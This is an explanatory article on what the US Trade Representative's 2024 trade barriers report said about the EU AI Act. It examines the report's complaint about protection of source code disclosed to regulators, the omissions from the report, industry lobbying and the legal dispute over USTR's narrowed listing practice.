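# What the 2024 US trade barriers report said about the EU AI Act

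## What is the US trade barriers report, and where did the AI Act stand when it appeared?

The National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers, or NTE report, is the US government's list of foreign laws and practices that hinder American exports, investment abroad and electronic commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates and enforces US trade policy, publishes it every spring. The *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*, the 38th in the series, came out on 29 March 2024. It has more than 360 pages, about 30 of them on the European Union. Two sentences in the EU chapter deal with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They concern the protection of source code (the human-readable instructions of a program) when companies have to disclose it to authorities. The European Parliament had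 approved the Act sixteen days before the report came out.

### Section 181 and the making of the report

Congress first required the report in 1984, when it added section 181 to the Trade Act of 1974. The section appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Estimates of barriers to market access*. It requires USTR to identify and analyse the acts, policies and practices of each foreign country that significantly obstruct or distort US exports of goods and services, direct investment by Americans, or US electronic commerce. Congress added electronic commerce in 1998. The exports covered include intellectual property that Americans license abroad.

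USTR must also estimate how far each barrier distorts US commerce and, where feasible, how much more Americans would have exported or invested without it. This is hard to do. In the foreword to the 2024 edition, USTR explained that analysts can approximate a tariff's effect if they know how supply and demand respond to price, but that there is no ready figure for the cost that other kinds of rule add. Some entries therefore use industry figures, which USTR prints without endorsing. The EU chapter includes a US industry estimate that pesticide residue limits put more than $5 billion of American exports at risk, but the AI Act entry has no figure.

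The law requires USTR to send the report by 31 March to the President, the Senate Finance Committee and the appropriate committees of the House of Representatives, and to tell them what it has done about each barrier or why it has done nothing. USTR must then consult the committees from time to time about ways to tackle the barriers, including, in the words of the U.S. Code, "the possible initiation of investigations".

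USTR gathers material for the report from the Departments of Commerce and Agriculture, other agencies, US embassies, and the trade advisory committees, which bring outside advice into US trade policy. It also invites comments from anyone through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. According to USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), the notice for the 2026 edition, a useful comment names the foreign law, explains the problem, stresses any possible breach of a US trade agreement, and estimates how much exports would increase if the barrier were removed, using one of four bands from under $25 million to over $500 million. USTR publishes the comments, except for confidential business information. It keeps material left out of the report for possible use in later talks with trading partners.

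That last practice is consistent with USTR's warning in the 2024 foreword that leaving out a country or a barrier does not mean the United States has no concern about it. An industry complaint can be left out of the published text and still come up in a negotiation.

The 2024 edition sorts barriers into 14 categories. Three mostly concern goods: import policies (such as tariffs), technical barriers to trade, and sanitary and phytosanitary measures (food safety, and animal and plant health). The other 11 are services, digital trade, foreign investment, intellectual property protection, public purchasing, subsidies, state-owned companies, anticompetitive conduct, labor, the environment, and a category for other barriers, such as corruption.

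A law on AI could plausibly fall under several of these categories. The law firm Thompson Hine (2024) gave examples for each in a summary of the 2024 edition. Technical barriers include needlessly restrictive standards and conformity assessment, the testing and certification that a product must pass before sale. Digital trade includes limits on cross-border data flows and on internet-enabled services. Intellectual property covers weak patent, copyright and trademark regimes and weak enforcement. USTR put its 2024 remarks on the AI Act under intellectual property, so they address how the EU treats companies' proprietary information, not whether the Act's requirements are too heavy. The categories change over the years. In the call for the 2026 edition, USTR dropped digital trade as a separate category and moved barriers to data flows into services.

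### What a listing does

In the foreword to the 2024 report, USTR acknowledged that trade barriers "elude fixed definitions" but described them as government measures that "unduly impede the international exchange of goods and services". By listing a measure, USTR signals to Congress, American companies and the foreign government that the United States wants it removed or changed. USTR also uses the report to prepare for negotiations. In its press release for the 2024 edition, USTR (2024) said the report covered 59 markets and called it part of the administration's "trade policy tool kit" for opening them.

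The report covers significant barriers whether they are "consistent or inconsistent with international trading rules". USTR gives tariffs as an example. World trade law permits even a very high tariff unless the country has promised to stay below a certain rate, but the tariff may still keep American goods out, so the report can include it. If a measure violates an agreement, the United States has further remedies under its own trade law, at the World Trade Organization or through the agreement itself. USTR alleged no violation in its entry on the AI Act.

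Section 181 also attaches no tariff or other sanction to a listing, and it sets no deadline for the foreign government to respond. The effect is political, which is why some critics take it seriously. Public Citizen, in *National Trade Estimate Report*, calls the document "a value judgment" that tells the world which public policies the United States favours. The campaign group objects that USTR has for years labelled other countries' health, environmental and privacy rules as barriers. USTR acknowledged in the 2024 foreword that every trading partner has a sovereign right to pursue legitimate public purposes.

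The report can also list a measure before it becomes law. The same EU chapter has an entry on a cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services that the EU was still considering. The AI Act could therefore be included even though it was unfinished.

Sanctions come from another part of the Trade Act of 1974, Section 301. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) explains that USTR can investigate foreign practices and act against them, for example by imposing a tariff. USTR can use this power to enforce US rights under trade agreements or to respond to certain other foreign trade practices. The second Trump administration had opened six Section 301 investigations by October 2026. USTR must mention in the NTE report any Section 301 action it has taken on a listed barrier, and it discusses possible new investigations with Congress after the report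 is out, but section 181 does not require it to investigate a barrier because the report lists it.

The Special 301 report is a separate yearly review of how well trading partners protect intellectual property. It rates countries, whereas the NTE report lists individual measures. Section 182 of the same Act requires USTR to identify, within 30 days of submitting the NTE report, the countries that deny adequate protection for intellectual property or deny fair market access to Americans who depend on it. USTR designates the worst offenders as Priority Foreign Countries and may place others on a Priority Watch List or a Watch List, according to its *Public Hearing Regarding the 2024 Special 301 Review* (2024). Bulgaria, for instance, was on the 2023 Watch List because of online piracy.

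The U.S. Code requires USTR to consider information in the NTE report when it chooses Priority Foreign Countries. USTR can then open a Section 301 investigation into the practices behind such a designation, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A complaint about intellectual property in the NTE report could therefore eventually lead to tariffs, but the process is long and requires a separate decision by USTR at each step.

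### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Most AI systems, including spam filters and video games, are at the bottom level and face no obligations. In between, chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, must be labelled.

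The Act's heaviest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists as risky, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, use high-quality data, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. The provider must also prepare documentation detailed enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies. USTR's 2024 complaint concerns the information that companies have to give to regulators.

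The AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies use to build their own systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a history of the legislation, records that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI to the Commission's text in 2022, and that Parliament followed in 2023 with a layered scheme that covered generative models such as those behind ChatGPT. In the version that Parliament approved, providers of general-purpose models must comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training content. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report incidents.

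The EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies to American companies because *Article 2* covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their systems' output is used in the EU. A Texas firm that screens job applicants for an employer in Munich would be covered even if its software never left Texas. A European competitor would have the same duties, so in trade terms the Act is at most a non-tariff barrier, a rule other than a customs duty that hinders trade.

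### Two calendars

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament settled its position in June 2023. Negotiators for the two bodies met through the second half of the year and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. (The Commission's announcement, *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), is dated 8 December, probably because the talks ended late at night.) On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the agreed text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

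Parliament's vote did not make the Act law. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lawyer-linguists still had to check the wording and the Council still had to endorse it. The Council did so on 21 May 2024. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

The law requires each annual edition of the NTE report to cover the previous calendar year, so the 2024 edition lists trade barriers for 2023.

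| Date | AI Act | NTE report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | |
| 1 January 2023 | | Start of the year that the 2024 edition covers |
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | |
| 9 December 2023 | Provisional agreement | |
| 31 December 2023 | | End of the year covered |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's vote | |
| 29 March 2024 | | Publication, two days before the legal deadline |
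| 21 May 2024 | Council's adoption | |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | |

On the day USTR published its report, Parliament had approved the Act's negotiated text, but the Act was not yet in force and no company had to comply with it. Its duties were to apply in stages after entry into force, with the bans starting after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after twelve. The requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply. Under an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

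The AI Act was not yet final in March 2024, but USTR's description of it was already out of date. USTR noted that the Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 and criticised "drafts of the AI Act", but did not mention the December agreement or the March vote.

The reporting period only partly explains why the report omits the March vote and the provisional agreement. The vote fell outside 2023, but negotiators reached the agreement three weeks before the year ended. USTR also did not keep strictly to the period. The paragraph just above the one on the AI Act reports that the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected devices, appeared in the Official Journal on 22 December 2023 and entered into force on 11 January 2024. USTR had updated that entry but apparently not the one on the AI Act.

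## What exactly did the 2024 report say about the AI Act, and was it accurate?

The AI Act entry is on page 146, in the intellectual property section of the EU chapter, between a paragraph on the Data Act and one on royalties for recorded music. It has no heading of its own. USTR begins by describing the Act's aim as "a risk-based approach to regulating the development, deployment, and use" of AI products, services and systems. This description is fair and contains no criticism.

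USTR then criticizes drafts of the Act, saying they "neglect to provide strong, consistent, and transparent protection schemes" for the innovative and proprietary information in source code that companies must disclose to authorities.

USTR assumes here that an authority will sometimes require a company's code. It objects to how well the law protects the code when that happens, rather than to disclosure itself. A competitor who learns how a program works can use the same method without copying any code, and the company cannot make the method secret again. USTR refers to information "embedded in" the code, which suggests that it had such methods in mind as well as the code itself.

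USTR does not define its three adjectives. "Strong" presumably means that the safeguards prevent leaks, and "consistent" presumably means that authorities in different member states handle code the same way. "Transparent" could mean that a company knows who will see its code and on what terms. USTR also does not name an article of the Act or say which drafts it means. The criticism is hard to check because several versions existed by the end of 2023, and a flaw in one might not have been in another.

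USTR's complaint is also narrow. It does not cover the Act's bans, its requirements for high-risk systems in general, or its rules for general-purpose models, and it does not allege that the drafts treat American companies worse than European ones. Unlike some other entries, the AI Act entry makes no request of the EU and mentions no talks or plan to monitor the law. On the EU's deforestation rules, for example, USTR reports that the United States wants the EU to notify the measure to the World Trade Organization (WTO) so that other members can comment. On the EU's copyright directive, it promises to keep following the matter and to "continue to engage" with EU bodies.

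### Whose criticism it was

USTR often reports a complaint without adopting it. Two paragraphs above the AI Act entry, it discusses the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content and platform duties, and says "U.S. stakeholders" fear that new rules on the liability of online services may harm their copyrights and trademarks. It also attributes the concern about music royalties to stakeholders. Elsewhere USTR states the government's own concerns, writing that "the United States remains very concerned" about the EU's protection of regional product names.

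The AI Act entry contains neither phrase. USTR asserted as its own view that the drafts neglect to protect companies' information, whatever industry had told it.

USTR attributes very similar concerns to stakeholders in two other entries in the chapter, but it makes its complaint about AI without that attribution. One entry covers the Digital Product Passport, a digital label the EU was preparing with information about a product's life cycle. USTR reports that "some U.S. stakeholders" saw too few safeguards in it against the unauthorised disclosure of confidential business information. The other covers drug companies' comparable concern about clinical trial data that they submit to the European Medicines Agency.

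This may reflect drafting habits more than a deliberate decision, since the Data Act paragraph also cites no stakeholders. But that paragraph mostly describes the law's requirement that companies make data available even where trade secrets or copyright may protect it. Whether the AI Act's safeguards are strong enough is a matter of judgement, and USTR gave no evidence for its view.

The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of American and European consumer organisations, described the entry a little more mildly. Its statement on the report (TACD, 2024) said USTR still listed the DSA, the AI Act and the Data Act "in view of the possible effect" on intellectual property rights. "Possible" fits the paragraph on the DSA, which USTR wrote "may adversely impact" those rights, but USTR did not use "may" in its sentence on the AI Act.

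### The rest of the EU chapter

USTR does not mention the AI Act in the chapter's sections on technical barriers, public purchasing, services, digital trade or investment. But some of its general complaints about EU product rules would also apply to the Act.

One of the report's complaints concerns standards. EU product laws often set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards. A product that follows these standards is presumed to meet the law. USTR objects that only three European organisations can develop them and that two of the three generally exclude people from outside the EU from the drafting. Outsiders who do take part cannot vote. A product that follows an equally good international standard may therefore not get the same presumption. The AI Act relies on European standards in the same way, so an American company selling a high-risk AI system could face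 this problem.

USTR also criticises the EU's rules on testing and certification. The EU interprets them as requiring bodies that certify products under EU rules to be in the EU, unless a mutual recognition agreement provides otherwise. USTR argues that this delays exporters and raises their costs without making products safer. The complaint could matter for AI systems that need an outside assessment before sale.

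USTR also objects to how the EU makes laws. It says bills sometimes change significantly while the Council, the Commission and Parliament negotiate, without any new consultation or impact assessment, and that the EU often notifies other WTO members of draft rules too late for their comments to make a difference. The AI Act did change a great deal before it was adopted, most obviously with the addition of rules on general-purpose AI.

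None of this is criticism of the AI Act, however. USTR's examples of poor procedure are the EU's chemicals rules and Ireland's health warnings on alcohol. USTR had arguments it could have used against the Act but didn't, at least not by name.

Readers would most expect to find a law on AI in the digital trade section, which covered two subjects in 2024. One was digital services taxes, which several European countries levy on the revenue of large online companies. USTR reported that five European governments had agreed to let companies credit some of what they paid in these taxes against future corporate tax, and that the United States had ended its Section 301 trade actions against those governments in return. In February 2024 the parties extended the arrangement to the end of June.

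The other subject was network usage fees. European telecom operators wanted large online services to help pay for the networks that carry their traffic. USTR noted that Europe's telecom regulators had found the proposal unnecessary and potentially harmful, and that the Commission had concluded in October 2023 that no plan for such fees would proceed. The Commission was preparing a broader law on networks instead.

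USTR thus kept an entry on fees that the Commission had decided not to pursue, but included no entry in that section for the AI Act, which was weeks from adoption. The fact that the Act was unfinished does not easily explain the omission. TACD attributed the change to USTR's new approach, which recognises countries' right to legislate for public purposes.

### Compared with the 2023 edition

In the 2023 edition, USTR discussed the AI Act in two places. The intellectual property section (p. 167) contained the complaint about source code and a remark that such code was particularly valuable to small businesses. The digital trade section (p. 174) had a separate entry in which USTR warned that the Act's requirements "may impact AI exports". In 2024, USTR kept the source code complaint but removed the digital trade entry and the remark about small businesses.

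| Section of the EU chapter | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Complaint about source code, with a remark on its value to small businesses | Complaint about source code, without the remark |
| Digital trade | Separate AI Act entry: its requirements "may impact AI exports" | No AI Act entry |

The removal of the digital trade entry matters much more. Its phrase "may impact AI exports" was cautious, but could apply to almost anything the Act requires, from record-keeping to human oversight. Without that entry, the criticism concerns only what happens when a company has to show its code to an authority. An American company that thought compliance too expensive would have found some support for that view in the 2023 edition, but not in the 2024 AI Act entry.

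The remark about small businesses supported the source code complaint, which is the same for small and large companies. A firm with a single product can lose its whole business if a competitor learns how the product works, while a large company has other products and more lawyers.

USTR's 2024 report removed the AI Act and other EU digital laws from its list of digital trade barriers, but it still included the Act under intellectual property. TACD correctly noted both points, and called the removal "a significant and welcome change".

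### What authorities may demand under the Act

To judge the criticism, readers need to know when a company must hand over its code. The main provision on this for high-risk AI systems is Article 74 of the adopted Act, which makes market surveillance authorities responsible for checking these systems. These authorities are the national bodies that make sure products sold in the EU comply with its laws. The European Commission's *Article 74*, a page on its help site for the Act, explains that the article applies the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems and sets out the authorities' powers.

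The general law was written for ordinary products, so the Act adapts its terms. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that every reference to a product in that law now includes the AI systems the Act covers. References to an "economic operator" include all the companies and other bodies within the Act's scope.

Article 74 of the AI Act, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets its provider used to train, validate and test it. This access must be relevant and limited to what the authorities need for their work. They can get it remotely where appropriate, subject to security safeguards, for instance through an application programming interface, which lets one program query another.

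The conditions for source code are stricter. An authority must make a reasoned request explaining why it wants the code, and access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the rules, among other conditions. An authority therefore cannot ask for code as a routine part of every inspection.

These conditions come from the final Act, and USTR was criticising drafts. But Parliament had already approved the negotiated text when USTR published its criticism, so that text very probably included the conditions.

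Suppose a Texas firm's software screens job applicants for an employer in Munich. After the high-risk rules take effect, a German authority receives complaints that the software ranks older applicants unfairly low. The authority starts with the firm's documentation and data. If it finds that the training data included hardly any successful applicants over 50, that may be enough to explain the low rankings. The authority would then struggle to show that it needed the source code, and the firm would have good grounds to refuse access.

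Now suppose the data look sound but the rankings still make no sense. Perhaps a programmer wrote a rule that deducts points for long gaps between jobs, and the rule isn't in the documentation. The authority can't find the cause, so it has a much better argument that it needs the code. If it also meets the other conditions, the company has to provide the code.

USTR's complaint is about what happens once an authority's staff can read a company's code. The company wants to be sure that no competitor ever reads it. The limits on access make disclosure less common, but they do not protect code that an authority already has. The Act deals with confidentiality separately, in Article 78.

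### How much of the criticism holds up

"Neglect" is too strong a word for how the adopted law treats the issue. The legislators treated source code as more sensitive than documents or data, restricted access to it and gave confidentiality its own article. Page 146 of the 2024 report does not mention any of this.

The more modest claim, that protection may be weak or uneven, is harder to dismiss. Protection will depend largely on how authorities behave. The requirements for hiring systems do not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide whether it needs a company's code to check compliance with them.

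Companies have good reasons to worry in the meantime. Authorities in 27 member states enforce the Act, and some will have better security and more experienced staff than others. A company that sells the same system throughout the EU could receive requests from several of them, and a leak from any one would expose its methods everywhere. Authorities can also investigate jointly, with support from the Commission's AI Office, so more people could handle a case.

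The company is also in a weak position because the authority that wants the code is the one that first decides whether it is necessary. The company can dispute that decision, but it risks a conflict with a regulator that oversees its access to the market. If the code leaks, a fine or compensation will not make it secret again. Because the damage is permanent, a company needs to know exactly how the authority will store its code and who will be able to read it before handing it over. This is probably the best argument for USTR's position.

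A European company with a similar product faces these same risks, which weakens the case for calling them a trade barrier, though it does not make them less serious. American companies might still suffer more in total if they sell more of the systems concerned, but USTR did not try to show this.

USTR's focus on source code is a little odd. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and their code may be fairly conventional. The data sets a company has collected and cleaned over several years can be worth more to a competitor than such a system's code. Article 74 gives authorities access to those data sets on easier terms than to source code, but USTR's complaint did not mention them.

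## What had US industry asked for, and why did the report say less?

American technology companies had asked USTR to do much more than complain about source code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 42 EU digital trade barriers in *2023 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024), an excerpt from its comments for the 2024 NTE report. It criticised the AI Act on several grounds, but source code was not one of them.

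Comments were due by 23 October 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023). CCIA later updated its excerpt to 1 February 2024, so it also covers the agreement that EU negotiators reached in December 2023.

### The complaints about the AI Act

Many of CCIA's complaints were about uncertainty. It objected to unclear definitions, although it acknowledged that lawmakers had aligned the Act's definition of AI with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It thought the class of high-risk systems was too broad. It also warned that vaguely worded bans could cover harmless uses, such as sorting people by biometric traits to reduce bias.

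CCIA also complained that the Act did not clearly divide responsibility between the company that develops an AI system and the company that uses it. Suppose the employer in Munich adjusts the Texas firm's hiring software to favour a certain qualification, and the software then ranks women unfairly low. The two companies might disagree about who has to fix the problem. CCIA feared that such uncertainty would make using AI "infeasible" in many cases. That is probably too strong, since companies can settle some of these questions by contract.

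CCIA also complained about duplication. A product such as a medical device may already have to pass tests under other laws, and CCIA expected the AI Act to add a burdensome assessment of its own. It also said companies might not be able to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems with certainty.

CCIA most strongly criticized the rules for general-purpose AI models. In the December agreement, negotiators created a separate, stricter tier for models with "systemic risks". It covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission could add models below that threshold. CCIA called this approach "fundamentally flawed" and arbitrary, and expected it to burden American developers most.

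This was the closest CCIA came to accusing the AI Act of discrimination. The threshold applies to developers from any country, so CCIA's argument depends on American companies training most of the largest models. CCIA used figures to support the same kind of argument about other EU laws. It noted that 17 of the first 19 services the Commission designated for the DSA's strictest rules were American, as were 21 of the 22 services covered by the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the conduct of the largest platforms. It didn't give a similar count for AI models or estimate what the AI Act would cost exporters.

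The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, warned in March 2023 that the EU's approach to AI could make the EU's own digital market less competitive and hamper regulatory cooperation with its trading partners. The Chamber gave this warning shortly before USTR published that year's NTE report, in a letter to the co-chairs of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the two governments, rather than in comments for the report.

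### Where the source code complaint came from

The 2023 edition mentioned the value of source code to small businesses, which suggests that the complaint came from a group that represents them. An obvious candidate is ACT | The App Association, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms.

Two months before the 2023 edition came out, ACT | The App Association (2023) sent USTR comments for the Special 301 review of intellectual property protection. ACT said that requirements to hand over source code in return for market access were a trade barrier and exposed app developers to an "untenable risk of theft and piracy". It addressed the comments to USTR's senior official for intellectual property. USTR's own complaint appeared in the intellectual property section of the NTE report, so the people who drafted the complaint may well have read ACT's comments.

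The details differ, however. ACT objected to companies having to hand over code at all, while USTR's objection was about how well authorities would protect the code they received. ACT also raised source code rules when discussing China, not the EU. Its only comment on the EU's plans for AI was that regulation might pre-empt new and innovative uses.

A year later, ACT | The App Association (2024) repeated this point about AI and added "and related IPR [intellectual property rights] issues", without saying what the issues were. By then USTR had published its source code complaint once. If the two are connected, ACT may have picked up the idea from USTR.

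CCIA is an even less likely source. *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2022* (2023), an excerpt from CCIA's comments for the 2023 edition, mentioned the AI Act only as an example in a category of miscellaneous barriers.

No known industry filing contains the complaint that USTR made. The complaint may have come from another association, a trade adviser or a government agency, or USTR's staff may have come up with it. It is easier to explain why the complaint appears in the 2024 edition, since USTR was largely repeating what it had written the year before.

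| Complaint about the AI Act | Who made it | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad or unclear rules that burden companies and hold back new uses of AI | CCIA, ACT | General warning that the Act's requirements "may impact AI exports" | No |
| Stricter duties for the largest general-purpose models | CCIA | No (the EU agreed on them later) | No |
| Unspecified intellectual property issues | ACT, in January 2024 | Source code only | Source code only |
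| Weak protection for source code disclosed to authorities | No known industry source | Yes | Yes |

### Why USTR cut the digital trade entry

Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, explained the shorter report in a USTR press release the day it came out. She said the agency was returning the report "to its stated statutory purpose". Over the years, she said, the list had grown to cover foreign rules even where they might be "valid exercises of sovereign policy authority". The report's foreword made the same point in a line on each trading partner's sovereign right to regulate.

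Tai gave three examples of measures that did not belong in the report: South Africa's efforts to make its economy more equitable after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and restrictions on importing endangered species. Few exporters would object to licences for explosives. None of the examples was a digital law, though USTR's most disputed cuts were to the report's coverage of digital trade.

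In *The 2024 National Trade Estimates Report*, an analysis for Public Citizen, Bailey and Camarillo (2024) found that USTR identified digital trade barriers in 22 countries, down from 37 the year before. They also found that the number of subsections on data localization (rules that make companies keep data inside a country) fell from 17 to three. USTR removed its criticism of the DMA and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with the digital trade entry on the AI Act.

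According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2024), an unnamed USTR spokesperson described the new test to the press. USTR would first ask whether a measure was an effort to regulate in the public interest. If it was not, USTR would then ask whether it was a significant trade barrier. Under this test, a law with a genuine public purpose stays out of the report however much it costs American exporters.

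The AI Act would easily qualify as public interest regulation, since it aims to protect people from dangerous or unfair uses of AI. This is probably why USTR removed the broader entry, although Tai did not mention the Act in the statement.

The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, pointed to another likely motive in *USTR's 2024 Trade Barrier Report Makes U.S. Trade Policy More Consistent* (2024). Several of the foreign laws that USTR dropped from its report resembled bills in Congress, and it would have been awkward for USTR to criticize other countries for doing what the administration or Congress wanted to do at home. The DMA had much in common with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the GDPR with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and South Korea's law on app stores with the Open App Markets Act. The group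 named no American counterpart to the AI Act, so this explanation fits the Act less well.

### The decision at the World Trade Organization

USTR had begun to change its position on digital trade before it wrote the report. On 25 October 2023, two days after the deadline for comments, it withdrew US support for four digital trade policies in talks on electronic commerce at the WTO. ACT | The App Association's *Digital Trade* lists them as protecting cross-border data flows, opposing forced data localization, protecting companies against foreign governments' demands for source code, and opposing rules that unduly discriminate against American digital products. Companies that met the deadline had written their comments while USTR still officially supported all four.

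According to the industry groups that opposed the decision, USTR said the United States needed "policy space" for new laws on privacy and other issues before it could negotiate on digital trade. The groups replied that trade agreements already contain exceptions for such laws. They noted that 17 US states had passed privacy laws and that trade rules had not hindered them.

The decision also divided Congress. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, accused USTR of giving up its leverage against China's digital expansion. According to Bailey and Camarillo, nearly 90 other members applauded USTR because they feared that sweeping trade rules might conflict with their efforts to rein in the largest technology companies.

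USTR had thus stopped supporting WTO rules against source code demands, and five months later it criticised the EU for protecting disclosed code too weakly. These positions can be reconciled, because a government can want the freedom to inspect code at home and still expect foreign authorities to keep its own companies' code secret. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which Congress approved by a large majority, restricts governments from demanding source code but lets a regulator or court require it for a specific investigation, "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure". USTR's complaint about the AI Act concerned safeguards of this kind.

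USTR may instead have overlooked the conflict. The AI Act entry was already out of date when USTR published it, and it was in the intellectual property section, away from the digital trade text that USTR was cutting.

The complaint also fits poorly with the spokesperson's test. If the AI Act is an effort to regulate in the public interest, USTR should have left it out. USTR could answer that it accepted the law's purpose and objected only to a flaw in the drafting, but it could say the same about many of the laws it dropped.

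### How industry and campaign groups reacted

Industry groups attacked the report as soon as it came out. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said USTR had "failed at its most basic duty", to protect US economic interests abroad, and that the move "had been telegraphed for weeks". Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association (2024), linked the report to the WTO decision and called it "the latest blow to American entrepreneurs and startups". CCIA (2023) had welcomed the 2023 edition as a valuable assessment of barriers to internet businesses.

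NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, also criticised USTR. NetChoice (2025) said it had warned that USTR's inaction would give China an opportunity while EU regulation went unchallenged.

The AI Act was not central to these complaints. In a longer commentary, SIIA (2024) said the omissions that troubled it most were the DMA, laws in Australia and Canada that make platforms pay for news, and data localization rules in parts of Asia. It listed the remaining criticism of "elements" of the AI Act as one of the report's positive features.

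Campaign groups welcomed the cuts. In *Annual USTR Report Another Step Toward Biden's Worker-Centered Trade Approach* (2024), Public Citizen said the report was "no longer simply a hit list" of laws that large companies disliked. Public Citizen found that mentions of "digital" fell from 159 in the 2020 edition to 96 in the 2024 edition, and mentions of "data localization" fell from 32 to 10, but mentions of "digital services tax" barely changed, from 15 to 14. It argued that technology companies were therefore wrong to say USTR had dropped their interests entirely.

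The American Economic Liberties Project also approved of the new approach, but wrongly described the report as a list of "illegal" trade barriers. USTR can list measures that trade law permits.

Both TACD and the American Economic Liberties Project noticed that USTR still criticised the AI Act under intellectual property. TACD said that this and other remaining entries, such as those on cloud security and the EU's environmental rules, "appear to vitiate" USTR's claim that it would not list laws with a public purpose. TACD also suggested that the EU and the United States agree not to challenge each other's climate policies.

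### Did USTR have to list more?

The industry groups' most serious charge was that USTR had not followed the law. On 12 April 2024, business associations including the Chamber, CCIA, SIIA and ACT sent a memo to the two congressional committees that oversee trade. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024) carries 15 names, although SIIA announced it as the work of 12 groups. The associations said USTR had left out at least 80 digital measures it had listed in 2023.

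The associations' argument starts from the wording of section 181, which requires USTR to identify and analyse significant barriers and to consider listed factors, including a measure's relative impact on US commerce and whether an international agreement covers it. The associations pointed out that the list does not include whether the foreign government had a legitimate reason for the measure. They argued that Congress would have said so if it had wanted USTR to exclude measures on that ground.

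They also objected to the foreword, where USTR described the report's purpose as identifying "barriers the U.S. Government seeks to remove". They argued that because USTR must also explain to Congress why it has not acted on a barrier, Congress expected the report to include barriers USTR had chosen not to act on, and wanted to be able to question those choices. SIIA compared USTR to a prosecutor, who can decide which cases to pursue, but argued that this discretion did not allow USTR to leave violations of trade obligations out of the report.

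These are strong arguments against Tai's reason. A law can serve a good purpose and still keep American products out of a market, and section 181 concerns the effect on American commerce. If USTR leaves out every measure with a legitimate purpose, Congress cannot see what those measures cost. USTR could instead have listed them, explained their purpose, and said it did not intend to oppose them.

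USTR's best defence is that the law does not define "significant", so USTR has to judge which barriers matter enough to include. USTR also defines trade barriers as measures that "unduly" impede trade, and it is hard to decide whether an obstacle is undue without considering the reason for it. This definition helps USTR more than its critics, although SIIA quoted it to show that the report fell short. But USTR wrote the definition itself and cannot use it to narrow a duty that Congress imposed.

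USTR could have made a better case on the AI Act than it did. No company had to comply with the Act in 2023, and CCIA had not estimated its cost, so USTR could reasonably have concluded that the Act was not yet a significant barrier. But it did not give this reason, and it kept an entry on the EU's cloud certification scheme, which was also unfinished.

The associations asked Congress to press USTR to reverse course. They suggested that Congress could reconsider USTR's funding and authority for digital trade work if USTR did not intend to defend US interests in that area. They also appealed to a "bipartisan consensus" in favour of digital trade rules, but the split over the WTO decision suggests Congress was less united than they claimed.

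The associations did not mention the AI Act in the National Foreign Trade Council memo, but they complained that USTR had dropped foreign measures that force companies to disclose source code from its report. Source code was the only complaint about the AI Act that USTR had kept.

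## Did the 2024 criticism feed later US pressure on EU digital rules?

Business groups took their complaint about the missing barriers to the next administration. On 12 March 2025, in *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reminded the new US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, that the 2024 report had "attracted unusual controversy" by deleting barriers USTR had criticised a year earlier, and urged him to "amend this error". Greer's first report came out nineteen days later and again included the AI Act among the EU digital rules it covered.

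If the 2024 report influenced later US pressure, it probably did so through what USTR left out, not through the two sentences on source code.

### The AI Act in the 2025 and 2026 reports

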